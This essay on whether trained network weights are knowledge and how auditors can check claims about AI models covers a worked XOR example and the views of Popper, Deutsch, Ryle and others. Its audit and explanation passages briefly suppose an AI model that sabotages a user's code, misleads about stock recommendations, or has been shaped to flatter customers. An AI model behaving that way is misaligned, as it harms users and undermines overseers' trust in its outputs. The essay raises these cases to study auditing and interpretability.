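# Whether uninterpreted neural network weights are knowledge, and what it takes to audit them

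## What weights are, and what it means that no one has interpreted them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, and the constants it adds, are its weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them example by example until the network produces good outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed while the network runs. Such networks write fluent text, beat world champions at Go and predict the structure of proteins, but people can almost never explain from the weights how they do it.

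The ability a network gains in training has to come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, since training changes nothing else in the program. Some people call the weights knowledge, whether or not anyone can read them. Others compare them to a skill, and others see only an instrument, from which a person may or may not learn something. The disagreement matters in practice because companies make claims about what their networks will and will not do, and somebody has to check those claims against weights that nobody has interpreted.

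### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Strictly speaking, the constant is a "bias", and the multipliers and constants together are "parameters", but most writers call them all "weights". *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a model weight just as broadly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

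A unit's activation is the number it passes on. Activations are recomputed for each input, while weights stay the same. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe the two as complementary, with activations representing information and weights transforming it. Most of what researchers have found inside networks concerns activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work has uncovered a good deal of structure in activations, but that there has been little progress on understanding how the weights compute with it.

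Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the language models behind chatbots are trained. The model gets a snippet of text and guesses the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, and no one ever decides what a particular weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

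### A network small enough to read

The following nine numbers are the weights of a complete network.

```
1    1   −0.5
1    1   −1.5
1   −1   −0.5
```

Someone who stops here has every weight but probably doesn't know what the network does. The number 1 occurs five times, and looking at any one of them doesn't help explain it.

To run the network one also needs the plan of which number goes where. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 (off) or 1 (on). Two units, h1 and h2, receive both inputs, and an output unit receives h1 and h2. Each unit has one row of the numbers above:

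```
h1     = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
h2     = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)
```

The function "step" gives 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The sum for h1 is 0.5, which is positive, so h1 = 1. The sum for h2 is −0.5, so h2 = 0. The output unit then has 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 1. The other inputs go the same way:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
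|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. The table lists every possible input, so anyone who has it can predict the network's output perfectly. They could also have filled in the output column without seeing the weights, by running the network on each of the four inputs.

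We can work out how the network produces its output from the table's middle columns. The unit h1 is on when at least one input is on, and h2 is on only when both are. The output unit subtracts h2 from h1, so it is on when at least one input is on, but not both. This description of the procedure is an interpretation, a statement in human terms of what the numbers compute.

Understanding the procedure is useful when the network changes. Suppose someone replaces −1.5 with −2.5. The two inputs never add up to more than 2, so h2 can no longer turn on, the "not both" condition no longer applies, and the network now answers 1 whenever at least one input is on. A person who understands the procedure sees this at once. A person with the bare numbers has to run all four inputs again, and a person with only the output column cannot work it out.

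A different set of weights gives the same outputs:

```
 1   −1   −0.5
−1    1   −0.5
 1    1   −0.5
```

Here h1 turns on when the first input is on and the second is off, h2 turns on when the second is on and the first is off, and the output unit turns on when either h1 or h2 is on. This network gives the same outputs as the earlier one on all four inputs, but it computes them differently. Knowing exactly what a network does is therefore not enough to determine how it does it. Having the weights may not be enough either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on this same function and found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced it perfectly. Each sub-network had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

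The nine numbers are round because a person picked them. Training would produce numbers more like 0.83 and −1.27. It would also need a smoother function than "step", because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output of a step unchanged, which gives the algorithm no basis for adjusting that weight.

### Uninterpreted does not mean hidden

Weights are uninterpreted when people can run and inspect them, but no one can say what they represent or which procedure they carry out. The nine numbers were uninterpreted for a reader who had the formulas but did not yet know what h1 and h2 were for.

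Whether a company keeps its weights private or lets anyone download them has no bearing on whether anyone understands them. Interpretation also comes in degrees. Researchers may be able to explain how a model closes a bracket but not how it composes an argument.

### Why the small case does not scale

Mistral Large 4, a model from the French AI company Mistral (2026), has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active at a time. The weights are open, so anyone with enough disk space can look up any one of them. Reading them all at one number per second would take about 33,000 years.

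Nobody can complete the table of outputs by trying every input, either. Two on-off inputs give four cases, but three hundred give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Mistral's model accepts texts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

A long list of weights would be manageable if each number had one function, like an entry in a telephone directory. That is nearly true of the nine-number network, but not of large networks. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, in artificial networks and in brains, and that the larger units into which engineers divide a network don't have single functions either. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's weights have no obvious division into parts. Switching off h2 revealed its function, but this method doesn't always work. Quanta Magazine describes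 cases in which researchers deactivated one component and others changed their behaviour and took over its function.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) draws a sharp contrast between trained networks and ordinary software. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. After training, the same network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and compute anything they like from them. Even with this "complete description", as the paper calls it, neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

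Lillicrap and Kording argue that the weights are hard to interpret because they probably can't be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found a similarly short list for Go, though people have long tried. Recognising objects is probably more like Go, because it depends on many facts that don't follow from any rule, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A network that recognises objects well must have learned such facts, so its weights can't be reduced to a page of principles. The smallest networks that Lillicrap and Kording could cite for a standard image-recognition test still had about 100,000 free parameters, and nobody could interpret those either.

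This is a good argument that no short account of everything in the weights exists, but a weaker one that the weights are unreadable, since people can look things up in an encyclopedia even though it does not compress to a page. Lillicrap and Kording also set a high bar by expecting a useful description to let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training it. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on a personal website, objects that being unable to write the weights by hand does not mean being unable to understand them. It compares the weights to a compiled program, which also looks like meaningless numbers but which engineers can partly translate back. The comparison is imperfect, as the essay concedes, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had a readable source.

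Researchers have also made progress since 2019. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. They then rewrote by hand the part involved in predicting emotions, and they call this a proof of concept. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, while Mistral's has more than fifteen thousand times as many parameters.

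### Interpretability and audits

Interpretability research tries to make neural networks understandable to people, and mechanistic interpretability looks for the causal steps inside them. Sharkey and colleagues say that a person understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This standard is less demanding than being able to write the network from scratch. In what they call reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In the small network above, the parts were h1 and h2, the hypothesis was that h1 detects "at least one" and h2 detects "both", and changing −1.5 to −2.5 is one way to test it.

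An audit examines a model, or the company that made it, to decide whether a stated claim holds. The report *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders with deep access to non-public information should audit the leading AI companies, evaluating their systems and practices against standards and verifying their safety and security claims.

An auditor can check some claims about a network without interpreting its weights. For example, a single run is enough to check a seller's claim that the nine-number network never outputs 1 when both inputs are on. But no feasible number of runs can verify a company's claim that no phrase will make its trillion-parameter model sabotage a user's code. The auditor can then either test a sample of phrases and argue that it is representative, or examine the weights and rely on somebody's interpretation of them.

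### What "knowledge" might mean here

Lillicrap and Kording write that trained weights "contain the knowledge about many object types", and deny in the same paper that anyone understands how those weights work. Whether the weights literally contain knowledge depends on what knowledge is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional account, in which a person knows a statement if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Justification is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but most philosophers now think it does not exclude enough of them. In an example the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave in about 770, travellers see a mirage, walk towards it, and happen to find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true and they had reason for it, but it seems wrong to say they knew.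 Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and no revised definition has won wide acceptance.

Uninterpreted weights fit the traditional account of knowledge badly, because it requires a believer and a statement to believe. The row "1, 1, −1.5" is neither true nor false. A reader who has worked through the table knows that "this network answers 1 when exactly one input is on", because the sentence is true and the reader believes it for good reason. It is hard to say who knew anything before a reader interpreted the weights.

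But the account covers only knowledge of statements. Knowing a person and knowing how to ride a bicycle seem different, though philosophers dispute how knowing how relates to the other kinds. Some recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires true belief but not justification. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge does not require even belief. His quiz contestant, Albert, thinks he is guessing when he dates the death of Queen Elizabeth to 1603, yet he gets most such questions right because he once learned the answers. A network that answers history questions is a little like Albert, except that Albert undoubtedly has beliefs about other things. Karl Popper's "objective knowledge", the content of theories and arguments whether or not anyone believes them, is further from the tradition. So is tacit knowledge, which guides what a system does without appearing anywhere as a statement.

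### Three separate questions

Whether uninterpreted weights are knowledge depends partly on what "knowledge" means and partly on facts about the networks. People who think knowledge requires a believer will say no, whatever researchers find. Under a broader definition, the weights must still hold something with the right structure, and experiments can help show whether they do.

Whether anyone can criticise weights before understanding them is a separate question. Criticism here means searching for errors, by argument or by test. If the altered network, with −2.5 in place of −1.5, was meant to compute "exactly one", then running it with both inputs on exposes a mistake, even to someone who doesn't know what h2 does. It remains open whether that counts as criticising something in the weights or only as rejecting an output. A person can hold that weights are knowledge and also that no one can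 criticise them until somebody puts their content into words.

What an audit must show depends on the claim being audited. The auditor has to decide how much evidence from outputs is enough, when the claim requires examining the model's internals, and what would justify trusting an interpretation supplied by the developer or another machine. The auditor can make these decisions without settling whether weights count as knowledge.

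## The view that unread weights are already knowledge

Anyone who calls uninterpreted weights knowledge has to explain how there can be knowledge that nobody has. Karl Popper offered an explanation, with books in mind, in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968). He distinguishes physical things, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is reporting a state of mind. An examiner who certifies that a thesis contributes to knowledge is describing its content, which stays the same whether or not anyone believes it. Popper calls such content objective knowledge.

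Popper's objective knowledge includes false theories, the arguments against them, and unsolved problems. So a person who calls a network's weights objective knowledge is not claiming that the network's answers are true.

### Libraries and logarithm tables

Popper's opponents say that a book is only a means for one mind to produce thoughts in another. He replies by imagining two disasters. The first destroys every machine and tool, and people forget how to make or use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation restarts. The second disaster also destroys the libraries, and civilisation does not return for many millennia. The survivors know equally little just after either disaster, so the difference in what follows must come from the books.

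Popper's argument shows that the content of books can matter a great deal when no living person knows it. But the survivors in his argument keep their ability to learn, so it does not show that the content would matter if nobody could ever learn from it.

Now suppose the survivors find no library, only a printout of a large language model's weights and a manual describing how to arrange and multiply them. The printout is useless until somebody builds a computer again. Then they have a machine that answers questions about medicine and bridges, and recovery speeds up, although nobody can read the weights. Someone who thinks weights are knowledge will say the answers must have been in the printout all along, because they could not have been anywhere else. A sceptic will say people learned from the text the machine produced, not from the printout.

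Popper's logarithm tables are closer to a file of weights. In his example, a computer calculates and prints a series of tables to 50 decimal places, and copies go to libraries. The books are so cumbersome that years go by before anyone opens one, and nobody will ever look at many of the figures. Popper holds that even those figures contain objective knowledge, though no person thought of them, wrote them or read them. If he is right, the fact that an automatic procedure produced a network's weights and that nobody understands them does not stop them from being knowledge.

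Popper does require that a book be decipherable in principle to count as objective knowledge. Nobody has to decipher it, and a possible reader need not be human. He imagines that after humans die out, visitors from space or newly civilised animals find the unread tables and work out what they mean.

A nesting box in Popper's garden illustrates what "in principle" means here. For some years the birds did not seem to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it, started to build, and soon gave up. Whether the box suited birds was a fact about the box and the birds all along, and would have been even if Popper had taken the box down before any bird came. On this view, whether anyone could decipher a given set of weights is also already a fact, however interpretability research turns out.

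Popper also argues that a product can contain things its makers never put there. People invented the counting numbers, but nobody decided which of them would be prime. Mathematicians had to discover that, and some questions about primes remain open. Similarly, engineers who have trained a network still have to discover what it contains.

Other parts of Popper's text count against grouping weights with the tables. A figure in a logarithm table represents a theorem. The entry 0.30103 beside the number 2 is right or wrong by itself, but the −1.5 in the nine-number network is not. Popper describes objective knowledge as a by-product of human language and thinks criticism requires putting things into words. He also has a category that trained networks seem to fit better. He writes that an eye reacts to the events it is prepared for and is blind to others, so it has something like expectations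 built in. He calls such adaptations "biological analogues of theories", and classes dispositions to act as subjective knowledge.

A network that reacts to certain patterns in its input seems a lot like an eye. But people can copy, store and examine weights at leisure, as they can a book, and nobody can do that with an eye in use. Popper's categories do not settle whether weights are more like an eye or a book.

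### Knowledge that keeps itself in existence

The physicist David Deutsch agrees with Popper that knowledge doesn't require a knower, and he argues that it doesn't require language either. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he treats knowledge as information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain there. He uses the same idea in his papers on constructor theory, a proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. For example, a gene that helps build a wing helps the animals that carry it survive and reproduce, which makes more copies of the gene. So the gene holds knowledge of how to fly, though it contains no statement about air.

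Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that information of this kind is more resilient than any physical object. Brett Hall, the other interviewer, had just noted that weather wears down rocks everywhere on Earth, except where people have made them into buildings and keep repairing them. The knowledge of how to repair a building preserves it, and that knowledge can outlast any particular stone.

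Training puts weights through something like selection. It changes each weight roughly in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the network's error. When the network already predicts the next word correctly and confidently, there is almost no error to reduce, so the weights barely change. Weights that capture a regularity in the text therefore last because they help the network predict it.

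Weights can last without being knowledge. A unit that never turns on keeps its weights because small changes to them don't affect the output. Deutsch's definition excludes these weights, since it requires information to cause its own survival, and they survive only because they do nothing.

The case is stronger after training. Companies copy the weights of a successful model onto many machines and abandon those of failed ones, so the copies exist because of what the weights can do. It is hard to accept Deutsch's definition and still deny that such a file holds knowledge.

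The definition leaves open which parts of the file are knowledge. People copy all the weights together, so they also copy a wrong date that the network memorised from a web page. The test also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is about what users think it is. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, the weights responsible for flattery will survive, and those weights hold knowledge of how to please customers.

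Popper's logarithm tables do rather badly on Deutsch's test because nobody uses them, so nothing in them causes anyone to preserve them. Deutsch could reply that his definition is about a tendency in a suitable environment, and that among navigators the tables would soon be copied. The tests would still differ, since Popper's requires that somebody could understand the object, while Deutsch's requires only that it have the right effects. Weights in daily use therefore pass Deutsch's test whether or not anyone could ever understand them.

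Passing it in this way would put weights on a level with genes, which Deutsch thinks are more limited than human explanations. In the interview with Naval, he says that evolution can only make small changes, and that the organism has to survive each one. This is why no species has evolved a defence against asteroids, which strike once in millions of years and so exert no steady pressure. But a person can suggest in one sentence that an aeroplane's tail should be a single piece, and an engineer can criticise the idea without building a series of intermediate aeroplanes, most of which would crash.

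Training is more like evolution than like the engineer's work. Both training and evolution proceed in small steps, although training calculates a direction for each step, whereas mutations are random. Deutsch's definition therefore gives a reason to call weights knowledge, but no reason to think they contain explanations.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make that stronger claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call it the Explanatory View, describe it as "Deutschian", and contrast it with treating a network as an oracle, which makes predictions without giving reasons. If an AI recommends a stock, someone who treats it as an oracle can only check how its earlier tips turned out. According to the Explanatory View, the reason for the recommendation exists inside the network, and researchers can look for it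 there. Finding that reason matters most when the AI might have a motive to mislead, because then a good record is poor evidence about the next tip.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks succeed on inputs that were not in their training data. They say that observations have structure if a description of whatever generates them is shorter than the observations themselves. A year's record of the positions of an ideal pendulum fills many pages, but an equation and a starting position can replace it. The world has this kind of structure, and so does the training data drawn from it. A network does well on new cases to the extent that it has learned this structure. Networks trained on randomised data, which has no structure to learn, may memorise their examples but never generalise.

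Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the result an "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for something original. This is an idealised account of how the network behaves on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They do not claim that every such account is interesting, since a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on what they call "bags of faulty heuristics".

An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations, so something inside the network has to represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for this from Jacqueline Harding, and the unit h2 in the nine-number network meets them all:

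- **Information.** The activation has to carry information about some property. The unit h2 is 1 exactly when both inputs are on.
- **Use.** The network has to use that information. If someone switches h2 off, the network gives the wrong answer when both inputs are on.
- **Misrepresentation.** It has to be possible for the activation to be mistaken. If someone forces h2 to 1 while only x1 is on, the output unit computes 1 − 1 − 0.5, and the network answers 0, as it would if both inputs were on.

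All of these conditions concern activations. A file of weights has no activations until somebody runs the network or works through the calculations by hand, so strictly speaking the file contains the means of producing representations. This need not be a problem for someone who combines the two views, because Popper's condition is also about what could happen.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that large networks contain representations of the world. Hilary Putnam, whom they quote, argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. The best theories are therefore probably approximately true, and the entities they mention, such as electrons, probably exist. Networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, in image recognition, Go, language and programming. Ayonrinde and Jaburi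 argue that this success would be just as miraculous if nothing inside the networks corresponded even roughly to the things they make predictions about.

The argument is persuasive against the idea that a network only stores memorised examples, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the network contains correct explanations. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries using circles that do not exist. His system matched the timing of the planets' apparent motions, but his account of why they moved was wrong. A network could likewise predict well and contain a wrong explanation.

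Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument does not support this, since it shows at most that there is some structure to find. Méloux and colleagues' study of small networks makes uniqueness doubtful, because each circuit they found had hundreds of consistent interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what concepts that person already has and what they want to use the explanation for. They could say that the hundreds of interpretations are different descriptions of one ur-explanation, but they would have to show this, and they do not try to.

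### Is a compressed model a theory?

*Billion-Parameter Theories* (Linehan, 2026) goes further and calls a trained network a theory of its subject. Linehan observes that the great successes of physics fit into formulas as short as F = ma. The same approach did not work for economies, climates or languages, although people had assumed it would work for everything. Complexity science, which studies such systems, produced general ideas like the power law, a pattern in which small events are common and huge ones rare. These ideas describe the overall shape of what will happen, but not the specifics a person would need to intervene.

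A language model is tiny compared with everything people say and write, even though it is enormous next to F = ma. It loses detail, but people can use it to make predictions and to ask what would happen if things were different. For Linehan, that makes it a theory of language "in every sense that matters". The essay suggests that a theory of a particular economy or climate will always be vast.

Linehan is probably right that some subjects have no short theory. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point about recognising objects. But compression does not make something a theory. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the file it compresses. They reserve "explanation" for compressions that help somebody understand. By that standard, an uninterpreted network is at best a theory that nobody has yet been able to use to understand its subject.

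Linehan partly concedes this by dividing the theory into two layers. The trained weights are large and specific to one subject. The architecture, which is the plan for how the weights connect before training sets their values, might be small and universal, and Linehan thinks it might be the sort of good explanation that Deutsch would champion. However, an architecture that works equally well for economies and climates contains no information about either. It could help explain how learning is possible, but what the network has learned about the economy would still be in the weights, which nobody can read.

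### The bet that people can understand it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism concerns whether people could ever read that layer. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that holds implicit explanatory knowledge. In the weak version, they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both versions apply to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", a term Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

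The principle would fail if networks depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what a network does but which nobody could translate into human terms, whatever the effort. A network may well use concepts that no person has at present, but many of these could be like the concepts of an unfamiliar science, which people can learn with good teaching and some effort. If there are many alien concepts, there is a limit to what interpretability research can explain.

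Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for the principle. They regard it as a conjecture that interpretability researchers already rely on, and they ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. Machines may reach new results in mathematics and science before people do, and if the principle is true, people could learn those results by studying the machines.

They do indicate what a human-understandable explanation would look like. It should be in natural language or some other form people can read, and fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters. This limit on length is much looser than it sounds. For a network with a trillion parameters, an explanation as long as the square root of that number would have a million words, about ten thick books. An explanation as long as the number of parameters raised to the power of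 0.9 would also meet the limit, but it would have about 63 billion words, which would take someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute about 480 years.

The closest thing to an argument for the principle is an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers in a similar way, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a theory along these lines. But a person with enough paper can already imitate any network by doing all the multiplications, and will not understand it any better afterward. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that such a step-by-step record is always available as an explanation but is usually not a good one. The analogy needs to show that people can find a better explanation, and the ability to imitate a network does not show that.

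Popper's condition requires less than Explanatory Optimism because he accepts any civilised reader, human or not. For Popper, a network's weights may be objective knowledge even if only a non-human intelligence could ever understand the network, though auditors could do little with such knowledge.

### The free-key objection

All of this assumes that the weights contain something definite to decipher. Readers of a logarithm table already know its notation, but nobody has learned to read weights. That difference alone does not refute Popper's argument, since his visitors from space would not know human numerals either. But the table contains patterns that would help them decipher it. The entries for 2 and 3, 0.30103 and 0.47712, add up to 0.77815, the entry for 6, and thousands of other entries fit together in the same way. Visitors who knew some arithmetic could notice this, and a wrong guess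 about the numerals would break the pattern.

Without a check of that kind, decipherment is worthless. The letters KDW become CAT if they are moved back through the alphabet by 8, 3 and 3 places, and DOG if they are moved back by 7, 15 and 16, going round from A to Z where necessary. With a free choice of key, KDW can be deciphered as any three-letter word, and a long enough stretch of random letters can be deciphered as *Hamlet*, because all the content comes from the key. Popper's condition would then exclude nothing, since "somebody could decipher these weights" would be as true of noise.

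Defenders of the view can reply that a network, unlike KDW, computes something. Its architecture fixes which numbers to multiply and add, so running it produces definite activations and outputs that any reading has to match. If h2 in the nine-number network means "the first input is on", as someone might claim, then h2 should be 1 when x1 is on and x2 is off. Running the network gives 0, so that reading is wrong. A reading also has to predict what happens when someone changes a weight or forces a unit on or off, which rules out many more readings.

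Readers could still get around this by complicating the key until it fits every run. Counting the key as part of the message prevents this, because a reading as long as the weights is only a copy of them in another form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "Good explanations are compressions, not cryptography". They are discussing proofs that convince people of a statement without helping them understand it, but the remark also applies here.

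The reply therefore defeats the extreme form of the objection, that people can read whatever they like into a network. How much freedom of interpretation remains depends partly on which inputs people try. For example, h2 could be read as "both inputs are on", "the inputs add up to more than 1.5" or "the inputs multiplied together make 1". These readings agree on all four permitted inputs. They differ only if someone tries other values, such as 0.8 for each input, which add up to 1.6 and turn h2 on, although their product is only 0.64. If the network never receives such values in ordinary use, that use provides no evidence for one reading over the others.

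Running a network also cannot show what its inputs represent. If x1 and x2 are the two switches on a staircase, the nine-number network computes whether the lamp is lit. If they are binary digits, the output is the last digit of their sum, and h2, which looked like a correction, is the digit to carry. The weights are identical in both cases, so which interpretation is right depends on how people have connected the network to the rest of the world.

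For language models this problem is smaller, because the text that goes in and comes out already means something to people. But the network handles only numbers, and a separate list pairs those numbers with words and pieces of words. Popper's visitors from space would need the architecture and the list as well as the weights. Without the list, they would have a machine that turns one meaningless series of numbers into another. If anything here is knowledge in Popper's sense, it is the weights, architecture and list together. This is a minor concession, since a book also depends on its language.

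A harder difficulty is that the reply applies equally to a network that has learned nothing. An untrained network also runs, using random starting values, and claims about what its units do are also true or false, but nobody would say that it knows anything about language. Running a network explains why a reading of its weights can be correct, but not why what the reading describes should count as knowledge. To explain that, a defender has to return to what training adds, either success on new cases, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, or survival because of what the weights do, which Deutsch stresses.

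With those additions, there is a good case that the weights contain definite, learned content. The case that somebody could decipher most of it is much weaker. Each part of a network that researchers explain is shown to be decipherable, but decades of failure would not show that the rest is indecipherable, because a better method or a cleverer reader might still succeed. Popper's condition is therefore almost impossible to fail, even though he valued theories that could fail a test.

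## The view that weights hold know-how, not statements

A skill can count as knowledge even if nobody can explain how it works. Most cyclists know how to ride but can't explain how they keep a bicycle upright. If weights hold skills rather than statements, it isn't surprising that nobody can read them, and they can still count as knowledge.

### Skills without rules

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how from knowing that in the 1940s. Someone who knows that Sussex is an English county knows a statement, while someone who knows how to play chess has an ability. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), which applies the distinction to neural networks, quotes Ryle's example of a wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but has no recipe for doing so. Ryle thought that people usually have a skill before anyone states its rules, and that the rules mostly help beginners. People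 were already reasoning well when Aristotle extracted principles from what they did. A boy learning chess may recite the rules during his first games, and later follow them without fail when he can no longer recite them.

AI researchers ran into the same problem in the 1970s. They wanted to build programs out of the rules that experts use, but the experts often couldn't say which rules they used, if any.

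Know-how is also easy to check. Anyone who doubts that a ten-year-old can play the piano can ask her to play. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* argues that networks have know-how by this standard. They recognise images, transcribe speech, translate and play Go, all of which are skills when people do them. People trust such skills in one another without an explanation, so the lack of one is not in general a reason to distrust a network.

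The paper makes one exception, for cases where strange mistakes are dangerous. Imperceptibly changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant can make a network classify it as a car. A few sticky notes can keep a self-driving car's network from recognizing a stop sign. These failures also weaken the easy check. A girl who plays one difficult piece well can almost certainly play others, which we know because we understand how human skills extend and where they break down. We know much less about how a network's skills extend, so the same number of successes is weaker evidence.

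### Knowledge with a rationale

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* contrasts know-how with what it calls knowledge with a rationale, which people can support by connecting it to other things they know. It uses an example from Leibniz. Every people known to the ancient world saw day turn to night and back within twenty-four hours, and countless observations confirmed the rule. But the rule is false in the far north, as visitors to the Arctic islands of Nova Zembla discovered. More observations from Greece and Rome would never have exposed the error. Newton's physics, together with the rotation of the Earth, explains why the rule holds where it does and why it fails near the poles. Because the same physics explains pendulums and tides, observations of them also support the corrected rule, even though they seem unrelated to nightfall.

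To build a rationale for a result, a researcher needs some idea of what the result depends on. In the paper's main example, Ancel Keys compared groups of people in seven countries and found a correlation of 0.84 between the share of calories they got from saturated fat and their rate of death from heart disease. Japanese people ate little saturated fat and had little heart disease, but their genes might have protected them. So Keys looked at Japanese emigrants to the United States who had adopted an American diet, and found about the same rate of heart disease as in other Americans. He could rule out the genetic explanation because he knew that his correlation was about fat. Someone with an accurate prediction from an uninterpreted network often doesn't know which input features the prediction depends on, and so doesn't know which alternative explanations to test.

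For this reason, the paper concludes that networks do not, in general, provide knowledge with a rationale. Its example is a network trained on an employer's past decisions to select job applicants. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can demand reasons in court, but the employer has none to give. The network may have learned the prejudices of earlier managers without anyone knowing.

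The paper allows that research into explaining networks may change this. It also accepts philosopher Emily Sullivan's point that people can learn something about a network from its training data. Her example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from medical records. It was good at predicting schizophrenia and severe diabetes but had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easier. Without interpreting any weights, its developers came to suspect that this was because doctors screen for diabetes in routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record didn't distinguish the sick from the healthy. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the disease.

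The argument that networks provide no rationale is strongest for those that output only a verdict, such as "hire" or "reject". A language model can also write a proof, which mathematicians can check without knowing anything about its weights. If the proof is correct, they have knowledge with a rationale. But that rationale is in the text, and it may not describe how the network arrived at the result.

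### Why performance is not enough

A program that looks up its answers in the four-row table for "exclusive or" would be as reliable as the nine-number network. If know-how requires only good performance, the program has it too, and we learn nothing about a network's weights by saying that the network has know-how.

Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, accepts that networks have know-how of a "thin, performance-based" kind within the area of their training, but denies that they have tacit knowing in the philosopher Michael Polanyi's fuller sense. He argues that networks have no body and nothing to lose, and that their responses come from mathematical optimisation, not from meaning anything. He adds that being opaque is not the same as being tacit, since an untrained network is just as opaque as a trained one but has no skill.

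People who think that tacit knowledge needs a body would not accept any discovery about the weights as evidence that a language model has it. But many people who say that a model knows the capital of France mean only that something inside the model corresponds to that fact and causes its correct answers. Researchers can investigate whether this is true.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs, just as there are no witches. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its type.

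Ramsey and colleagues start from a set of ordinary assumptions about beliefs, which they call "propositional modularity". People assume that beliefs are about something, that they cause actions and further beliefs, and that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also assume that one belief can affect what someone thinks or does while another plays no part. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have used either belief or both to reach that conclusion, but we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

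They then built a network that seems to violate them. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as patterns across the inputs, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had 73 weights.

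The network could generalize beyond its training. It had learned that dogs and cats both have fur, paws and fleas, and that dogs have legs. When Ramsey and colleagues gave it "cats have legs", a statement absent from its training, it correctly answered "true". It also correctly rejected "cats have scales".

All the propositions go through the same four hidden units, and each weight helps with many propositions, so none of the 73 numbers on its own stores "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused a particular answer.

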